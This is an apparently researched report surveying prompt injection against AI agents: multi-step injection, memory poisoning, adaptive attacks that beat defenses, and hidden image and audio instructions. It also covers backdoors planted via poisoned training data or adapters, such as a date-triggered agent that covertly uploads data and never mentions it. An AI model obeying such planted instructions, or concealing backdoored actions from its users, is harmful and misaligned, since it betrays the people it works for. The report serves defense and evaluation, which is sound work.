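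### Attacks that take their time

An attacker can also spread an attack over several steps. AgentLAB contains 644 such cases in 28 simulated environments. One language model plans the attack, a second writes the hostile text and revises it based on the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack succeeded.

In the version Jiang and colleagues call task injection, the attacker inserts innocent-looking steps between the user's task and the hostile one. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. An instruction to send an email would look out of place, so the planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, after which sending a message seems natural. The added steps raised the success rate from 2.1% for the single message to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate stayed at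 zero.

AgentLAB's overall averages can mislead readers about the risk from outsiders, such as someone who sends a hostile invoice, because the user is the attacker in two of its five attack types. In one of these, the user leads the agent through a series of individually harmless tool calls that together do harm. This attack worked 73.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and accounts for much of the model's 28.9% average.

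Memory poisoning is different because the planted text causes harm in a later task. In AgentLAB's example, an agent reads an email, some code and a product page during ordinary work. Each contains a hidden remark about the user's habits, such as a preference for automatic uploads, and the agent saves these remarks as facts about the user. Later the user asks it to post each line of a text file on social media, and one line contains a social security number. An agent with a clean memory should stop there, but this one retrieves the false preferences and posts every line.

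A filter has to catch the remarks when the agent first reads them, and at that point they look like ordinary notes about preferences. AgentLAB's attackers also revise the remarks until a judging model rates them inconspicuous.

Memory poisoning success rates ranged from 34.6% on Llama 3.1 to 67.3% on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every injected task but failed in 38.8% of the memory cases, so resisting planted commands evidently doesn't protect a model from information planted in its memory. A classifier that scanned tool results for malicious instructions cut task injection on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, but cut memory poisoning only from 63.3% to 31.6%. On Claude, the classifier reduced memory poisoning only to 32.7%, while repeating the user's request at each round reduced it to 8.1%.

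These rates cover the whole sequence, from planting to harm, so they don't show whether a failed attack failed because the agent didn't save the false note or because it didn't act on it. A company needs that breakdown to decide what to fix. If agents save almost every false note but act on only half of them, the company should focus on what the agent writes to memory. For instance, the accounts agent could refuse to save a bank account that came from an email.

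### Why a fixed attack overstates safety

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a defense and redesigns the attack to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks. The reported attack success rates for most of these defenses had been near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

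The attacks run in a loop. An attacking program proposes wordings, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better versions. One variant trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, another generates new wordings from the best old ones, and a third uses people.

Prompt Sandwiching, one of the 12 defenses, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the hostile action as a prerequisite for the user's request, so repeating the request reinforced the attack. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

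MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, the calls probably came from planted text. The search got past this defense 76% of the time without details of how it worked. With those details, the rate rose to 95%, because the search could produce text that didn't trigger the attacker's tool calls in the second run.

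These attackers had advantages that a criminal lacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score. Someone who emails invoices to a company may not even get a reply. They argue, as is usual in security, that a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker lacking resources or knowledge. That is a sound way to judge a defense, but it means the 90% figures show what is possible, not what a typical fraudster would achieve.

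Adaptive attacks that use fewer resources succeed less often, but they still get past defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026) limits its attacker to a small number of queries. In its test on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier built to catch injections, blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive version succeeded 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same classifier with a stronger attack and a different set-up. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small open model and found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) includes an earlier result, also 50%, across eight defenses.

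A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) describes a way of training agents to resist injection and reports an automated adaptive attack on the trained agents. The attack failed, but the attack program never received a useful signal about which wordings were better, so it couldn't improve them. The paper therefore does not count the result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

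Kurakin and colleagues' November 2026 experiment is the most informative of the newer tests because it varies the attacker. The researchers built 100 scenarios like the tutoring one and assigned 16 copies of an attacking model, in eight pairs, to each. The copies shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and had up to 320 tries per scenario between them. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every try.

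| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A test that used only Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker would have recorded no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. But when Argon attacked a copy of itself with the full budget, it succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Adaptive tests can therefore also become outdated as better attackers appear. The open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did badly against every attacker, although they do well on ordinary measures of ability.

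The 34% failure rate should not be read as the risk of a stolen payment, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models and chose harmless goals, such as recording a heart rate. They wanted to measure whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source, without counting refusals based on recognising a crime. This is reasonable, especially since an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful act. But a model that logs a stranger's heart rate might still refuse to send a payment to a new bank account. In a smaller test with malicious goals and the protections on, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The attacking model was also weaker in that test, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the protections.

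### One per cent, a hundred times

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459. An attacker could afford that many attempts because email costs almost nothing to send.

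However, independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, an attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than the assumption implies. Suppose the accounts agent handles ten kinds of document. Nine resist every injection and the tenth fails 10% of the time, so the average failure rate over all ten is still 1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and sends 100 documents of that kind has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine of the ten kinds never fail. An attacker who knows which kind is weak will almost certainly succeed.

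The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Assuming independence gives a close estimate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the rate for 100, as one would expect if attacks succeed early in many of the easy cases and the rest are harder to break.

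The public contest shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly, at roughly 324 per scenario, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 of the 37 did, or 35%. That is far below the estimate but 70 times the headline rate of 0.5% per attempt, and it is arguably the more relevant figure for a company whose agent does one job all day.

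Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can reuse whatever works. Kurakin and colleagues measured this by using Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attackers worked from a fixed list of strategies, the model withstood 150 tries in 34% of scenarios. When they started with an empty list and added each successful strategy, it withstood 150 tries in only 5%. The formula would have understated the danger here, since every success raised the odds of the next.

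A company can also make later attempts less likely to succeed by responding to earlier ones. A hundred strange invoices from new senders are easier to notice than one, and a mailbox that blocks a sender after the second suspicious message ends the series early. None of the published rates accounts for a defender who reacts this way.

### What the companies report

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in the system cards for new models. The useful ones state the setting and the number of attempts, because success rates can vary widely with both. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, which is still too high for an agent that can make payments.

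Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successes would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Argon also appeared perfect until it faced a stronger attacker. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two successors in November.

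Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which fewer than 1% of attacks reused from the public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models. Those attacks no longer change. The rate in the adaptive test was 34%, probably both because the attacker was stronger and because the goals were harmless.

OpenAI's models appear in comparisons made by others. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 reported attack success rates as high as 92% against rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its later article noted that OpenAI had conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI has since built GPT-Red, which improves a model's resistance by training it against an attacking model.

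### Training, filters and limits on what an agent can do

Training has produced the clearest progress so far, since the latest models resist attacks that worked on their predecessors. Its weakness is that a model learns from the attacks its trainers thought of. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, and meaningful robustness came only from training against attacks that improved along with the model. GPT-Red follows that approach. Training also adds no step when the agent runs, so even a company that expects a determined attacker has little reason to prefer a less resistant model.

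Filters are easy to add to an existing agent and stop careless attackers, but a good injection can look like ordinary office correspondence. One successful example in *The Attacker Moves Second* resembled a routine company policy about deleting temporary files. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many real policies. In AgentDojo's original tests, a detector that scanned tool results for GPT-4o cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell from 69% to 41%. A finance department that lost that much work to false alarms would probably switch the filter off.

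MELON has a different cost, because it runs the model twice. That roughly doubles the computing for each task, before counting any false alarms.

Other designs assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model, so they limit the harm that can result. CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known. If the accounts agent used it, one model would receive only the manager's request and write a short program to read the invoices, look up the suppliers and request the payments. A second model, with no access to tools, would read the invoices and fill in names and amounts. Ordinary software would run the program, track where each value came from and check this against the company's rules before every tool call. A sentence in an invoice couldn't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the invoice.

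The invoice could still supply a false account number, since the program takes the number from the invoice. CaMeL can reliably enforce a rule that payments may go only to accounts from a confirmed supplier record, but someone has to write that rule. The same check would have stopped the €8,400 payment in the earlier example.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do, much smaller than the loss with the detector. The loss probably varies by type of task. A request such as "do what the supplier asks in her email" is hard to plan without reading the email, so an agent that mostly handles such requests would lose more than average. Such a design can ask a person to approve doubtful steps, but people stop reading approval requests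 when they handle them all day.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes counting those approval requests as a drawback of a defense. It also suggests testing attacks such as tricking the approver, forging the labels that record where data came from, and probing the rules for gaps. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether designs like CaMeL would keep attack success rates near zero against a strong attacker who knows the rules.

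AutoDojo tested ten defenses and found that some still protected the agent under adaptive attack, especially those that work across the whole system. Companies can also combine approaches. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft marks outside text for the model, runs a filter called Prompt Shields and has developed FIDES, which controls where information from untrusted sources may flow. For the accounts agent, it probably makes sense to fix the payment rule first, then choose the most resistant model, and add a filter only if it lets nearly all the real invoices through.

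## Experiments with hostile images, sound and mixed inputs

Most of those filters check text, but many agents also process screenshots, scanned documents and speech. Researchers have hijacked agents through all of these inputs, with success rates from about 4% to nearly 100%, depending on how they hid the instruction and what they counted as success.

### Four ways past a text filter

The simplest method is to write the instruction as readable text in an image or on a screen. A text filter misses it because the model receives pixels. A company can close this gap by transcribing images and filtering the transcript, but it then faces the usual problems of filtering text.

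An attacker can also change pixels or sound slightly so that the model responds as if it had received an instruction. The attacker's program usually needs access to the model's internals to calculate how each pixel or sound sample affects the output. It then makes thousands of small adjustments until the model produces the text the attacker wants. Transcribing such an image doesn't reveal the attack, since the image contains no words.

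Some instructions appear only after software converts a file. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, and each pixel in the small version is a weighted average of several in the original. An attacker who knows these weights can set the original pixels so that words appear in the small version. To catch them, a filter would have to check the smaller image that the model receives.

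Finally, an attacker can split a payload between media. An email might ask the agent to use the details in the attachment, and the attached scan might contain only an account number. A filter that checks each part separately may find nothing wrong with either.

### Readable instructions on a screen

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used 306 test pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. Each page displayed a hostile instruction in a pop-up, chat message or email, such as an instruction to find a file of bank details and use it to fill in a form. The attacker knew nothing about the user's request or the agent's design.

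Computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and can control a whole machine, completed the attacker's task in up to 51% of cases on a single platform. Browser-use agents, which work only inside a browser, did so in up to 100%. But browser-use agents can also read the page's code, which contained the planted text, so their 100% rate isn't evidence that an image alone hijacked them. The computer-use agents also had Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection.

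The user's request strongly affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that already sends payment requests may therefore be easier to hijack than one that only sorts invoices.

Newer commercial models mostly ignore plain instructions of this kind. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions written in the style of VPI-Bench, which produced the intended tool call in 0% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It then tested a line at the top of the image that told the model to begin its response with the exact output the attacker wanted, rather than describing a task. To extract private data, the line gave only an opening such as "My SSN is", and the model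 supplied the rest. The model could still answer the user's question afterwards, so the attacker's request didn't compete with the user's.

The experiment used 100 questions about document images. For each question, an attacking model proposed 32 wordings per round for up to 50 rounds, using the target's replies to improve them. The attack produced the attacker's intended tool call, with exact arguments, in 47% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, it extracted private data at least 90% of the time on all three models.

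Those figures are for an attacker who can practise on the target. Against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, wordings reused from earlier successful attacks worked only 6% of the time without further search. An attacker who could send the accounts agent only one scanned invoice would probably succeed much less than 47% of the time.

An attacker can also keep the harmful part of an attack off the screen. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using pop-ups on 360 pages that displayed ordinary notices, such as an expired session. The button led to the attacker's sign-in or permission page, or downloaded a file, but its destination appeared only in the page's code. An attacking model adjusted the pop-ups to each defense, with up to ten tries per page. On average, the agents typed something into the fake sign-in page, granted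 the permission or requested the file in about 92% of runs.

Adaptation contributed less to that average than it seems, because the unadapted pop-ups had already worked in 89% to 92% of runs with no defense, and several detectors never raised an alarm. Adaptation made the most difference against *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector that checks screenshots, where it raised the attack's success rate against the browser agent from 16% to 81%. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the test doesn't show how well a leading commercial model would resist these attacks.

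Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the unadapted attacks but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 77% for the browser agent.

### Changes people do not notice

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed altered pictures on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks. They trained each picture using the internals of the model they planned to attack. They limited each pixel's change to about 32 of 256 brightness levels, so a person might notice the changes but couldn't read an instruction in them.

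In 600 cases across five open models, the model produced the target command 84.5% of the time. The agent turned it into an action in 47.0% of cases, and the computer changed as the attacker intended in 20.3%, for example when the agent copied a private key. These three measures closely match model compromise, agent compromise and system impact. UI-TARS produced the command every time but never caused the intended change, so a study that reported only model output would have ranked it as the most vulnerable of the five models, even though it was the safest.

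The pictures also had to be in exactly the right place. In one test, a picture worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 after the team moved it. An attacker would need to know both the model and the page layout. Every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the hostile command easier to trigger.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, similarly altered audio recordings. They made the changes resemble natural echo, and trained each recording against many different user requests because a real attacker couldn't predict what the user would ask. Average success rates on 13 models ranged from 79% to 96% for requests not used in training.

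A voice attack can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played commands while the user was speaking. They disguised the commands as noise, sped them up, used another language or moved them into ultrasound. Many commands began with a phrase such as "Task updated" so that the model would treat them as new instructions. The team made 2,160 samples and tested 11 agents. Gemini 3 Pro followed the hidden command 69.1% of the time on average.

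The tests ran in a sandbox that recorded which tools the model chose, and the team warns that a real product might not carry out the same actions. But they confirmed some of the attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Their defense separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to one speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms in crowded places. The attack threatens a phone assistant more than an agent that reads a mailbox, because the attacker needs a loudspeaker near the microphone.

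### Text that appears after conversion

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The testers uploaded an image with large dark areas. When the software shrank the image, those areas turned red and revealed an instruction in black letters. The agent followed it and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The set-up approved every tool call automatically, so nobody had a chance to stop the email.

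The testers first had to work out how each product shrinks images, which they did by uploading test patterns such as checkerboards. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. The firm gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack is possible in real products but not how reliable it is.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how reliably a more general version works. They embedded instructions in 300 images of textures such as foliage and fabric. An image counted as a success if a model couldn't report the words at 512 × 512 pixels but could after the image was shrunk. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, about the size of an icon, but 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336.

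Those figures measure only whether the model could read the hidden words. Web agents that encountered the images took an action the attacker wanted in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline. This suggests that hidden words are a weak threat to agents unless they are also persuasive.

The sharp fall at larger sizes is compatible with the Gemini CLI result, because Trail of Bits tailored its images to each product's shrinking method, while Zhao and colleagues used the same images on every model. *Chameleon* (2025) also found that tailoring helps. Images that a program refined using the target's responses succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

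Blurring or compressing the images made almost no difference in tests by Zhao and colleagues. A detector that compares the text in an image at several sizes cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. Trail of Bits suggests the simpler approach of limiting upload sizes instead of shrinking images, or at least showing the user what the model receives. A preview wouldn't help with an accounts agent that processes its mailbox unattended.

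### Payloads split between media

There is much less evidence for split payloads. *Repeat-After-Me* has the closest large test, which simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord chat channel. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite a settings file that it loads at every launch. After 1,600 search steps, text alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text with an image worked in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, and got it to download and run a malicious script.

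But the text imitated a message from the agent's owner and the image contained a command, so neither part was harmless and a filter had something to detect in each. The team does not report a result for the image alone, so it is unclear whether the attack needed both parts.

An older attack called SSJ fits the definition better. As Chen, Wang and colleagues describe it, a recording spells out a harmful word letter by letter, and accompanying text helps the model reassemble the word. SSJ is a jailbreak, so the attacker controls both inputs. Someone who emails an invoice similarly controls both the message and the attachment.

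### How well attacks transfer

Attacks that depend on a model's internals transfer badly to unrelated models. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three methods that train an image on open models and then try it on others. Two failed on every target, even with no limit on how much they could change the image, and the third had a success rate of at most 10% on a commercial model.

The team suggests that the number of possible outputs explains this. An image classifier with K labels can give only K answers, so a small change to an image may be enough to produce a wrong one. A model that writes L tokens from a vocabulary of N has Nᴸ possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tool call of 20 tokens, that is 10¹⁰⁰, and one wrong token can spoil the call. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

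Readable text transfers better, presumably because a sentence means much the same to any model that can read it. Images the team optimised against Opus 4.7 produced the attacker's tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 85% when the team attacked those models directly. Wordings also worked with a different document and question on the same model, with success rates of 30% and 56%. Selected pop-ups from Zhang and colleagues worked in 84% to 95% of runs on two other open models.

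Chen, Wang and colleagues made recordings on their own machines that got voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out user data. They could do this because some providers publish the models behind their products, or closely related ones. A company that keeps its choice of model secret therefore gains some protection against altered pixels and sound, but less against readable instructions in a scanned document.

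### A separate category or another route

Cisco's framework lists multi-modal injection (AITech-1.4) alongside ordinary prompt injection, but puts cross-modal risks under a separate objective (OB-019). The appendix only names each entry, so matching experiments to entries takes some judgement.

| Cisco entry | Closest experiments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text injection (1.4.1) | Cao and colleagues; *Repeat-After-Me*; Zhang and colleagues | Strong, including on commercial models |
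| Image manipulation (1.4.2) | *AgentHijack*; Trail of Bits; Zhao and colleagues | Real effects, but only with the right model or shrinking method |
| Audio command injection (1.4.3) | Chen, Wang and colleagues; *Piggybacking on Perception* | Strong in the laboratory, with some tests on products |
| Video overlay manipulation (1.4.4) | None cited by Cisco | Appears to rest on reasoning |
| Contradictory inputs and modality skewing (19.1) | None cited by Cisco | Appears to rest on reasoning |
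| Split payloads (19.2) | SSJ; text with an image in *Repeat-After-Me* | Partial |

The entries with good evidence are thus mostly the ones that Cisco groups with prompt injection. There is little evidence so far for its separate objective or for its entry on sensor spoofing, which would matter to robots and vehicles. Chang and colleagues also cite no experiment on sensor spoofing.

OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications classifies instructions hidden in images, audio and video as prompt injection, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). These attacks have the same cause, damage and most reliable remedy as prompt injection through text. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defense to be a system that requires the user's confirmation before any input, including text in an image, can start a sensitive tool call.

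The main argument for a separate category is that hostile images and sound need different detection and testing. Chang and colleagues note that software needs different methods to find the same content in text and in an image. Text filters have no equivalent of comparing an image at several sizes or separating two voices. Text-only tests can also miss attacks, since the OpenClaw attack worked on GPT-5.5 only when it included an image.

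These are good reasons to test every input an agent accepts, but they don't require a separate threat category. Chang and colleagues use one set of categories for harmful content in all media, even though detection differs by medium. A company could likewise classify all of these attacks as prompt injection and record the medium of each. The accounts agent needs separate tests for emails, scans and voice messages, but the rule about confirmed accounts covers all three.

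## Experiments with poisoned models and tools

In the attacks described so far, someone sends hostile text, images or sound to a finished agent. An attacker can also tamper with the components a company uses to build its agent. Researchers have done this successfully at several points between a component's publication and its use in a running agent, although most of the models they tested are small or old.

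### From the publisher to the running agent

Suppose the accounts agent runs on an open model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The publisher trained the model on text from the public web, where an attacker could have posted documents. Another firm may then have fine-tuned it for office work by training it further on a smaller set of examples. That firm might publish a full set of new weights or just an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the original ones. The company's developers download the files, load them and perhaps compress the model to make it cheaper to run. Finally, they connect it to tools, whose descriptions become part of the model's input.

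Loading a model file can be dangerous even before the model is used, because some formats store code along with the weights and the loading program runs that code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware, for which scanners are the first defense. Chang and colleagues list several places where attackers can hide such code, including the stored instructions for rebuilding saved objects, custom layers in the model, the template that formats its input, and programs packed into the same archive. A company can avoid many of these by accepting only formats that store just numbers.

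A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Scanning a model for malicious programs doesn't detect a backdoor in its weights, because the weights are numbers and contain no program to find.

### Poisoned training data

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text,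 followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeable damage, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

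A backdoor that only produces gibberish would stop an accounts agent from working, but it wouldn't make the agent pay a thief. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test whether a backdoor from the original training survives the later training that produces an assistant, or whether it can make an agent take actions. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

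In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

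One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's computers. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path and 10.5% of prompts containing the rare string. It almost never wrote the command without a trigger, and it did as well as an unpoisoned model on ability tests.

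The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Imitation conversations in which an agent ran the command had a success rate of only 3.2% with the path trigger. A filter that looks for fake conversations in web data would therefore miss the more effective version.

The second study's 92.7% came from using about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the training text), so it doesn't apply to the first study's 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each, and that figure comes from a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about as much text as the first study's 250 longer ones (roughly 500,000 and 420,000 tokens). Making a model take a malicious action that survives later training therefore seems to require far more poison than making it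 produce gibberish. However, Hu and colleagues used only the weaker trigger in the 2,500-document test, and the path might have done better.

The attack's success rate with the path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The trend is worrying because leading models are far larger, but results from three small models are weak evidence of how those would behave. The rates count commands that the agent wrote, so they measure whether the agent was compromised, not the effect on the system.

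### Backdoors in published models and adapters

Someone who fine-tunes and publishes a model has a much easier job, because they choose all the training examples. *BadAgent* (2024), an early case described in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), fine-tuned agents to make harmful tool calls when a trigger appeared in the user's request or in something the agent read. Early triggers for language models were often strings that looked out of place, but according to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers have since moved towards triggers that blend into normal text.

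In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as the trigger. They trained adapters for two small open models on paired copies of conversations about software work. In one copy, the year was before 2026 and the agent did what the user asked. In the other, the year was 2026 and the agent also ran a command that uploaded data to the attacker's storage. The agent's replies to the user were the same in both copies, so the models learned not to mention the upload.

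The trained agents made the upload in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others. With the standard settings, none of their replies mentioned it. The original model, shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The larger of the two backdoored models matched the original's average across 18 benchmarks. A company that tested such a model in December 2025 could therefore have missed the backdoor, which would become active in January.

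In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never managed to install the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often made the upload even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to detect. Neither limit is much of an obstacle for a publisher, who can generate as many examples of either kind as needed.

The attacker also has to guess how the victim will use the model. *Kerkoporta* (2026) notes that agent software differs in its tools and tool-call formats, so a planted call has to match the victim's system. An attacker who doesn't know the name of a company's payment tool would probably choose a shell command, which works similarly on many computers.

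*AGENTQ* (2026) deals with backdoors that depend on quantisation, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. A company that tests the full model but runs a quantised copy could miss such a backdoor.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of it failed. Microsoft has built a scanner for open models that relies on three clues. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to repeat its poisoned training examples when prompted with the markers that normally open a chat. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording.

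According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, this result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's output varies, as it would if a coding agent inserted a different flaw into each program. It also needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use it.

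Other studies differ on how closely an input must match a backdoor's trigger to activate it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also activate the backdoors it tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) recovered phrases close to a known trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A defender may therefore find a strong hint of a backdoor without being able to activate it.

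Defenders can sometimes read a trigger from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But an attacker who knew the selection rule could defeat this method, much as adaptive attackers beat the prompt injection defenses described earlier. For adapters to image-generating models, *TokenScanner* (2026) caught 96.55% of the backdoored ones but also flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. A site hosting thousands of adapters would have to check many false alarms by hand.

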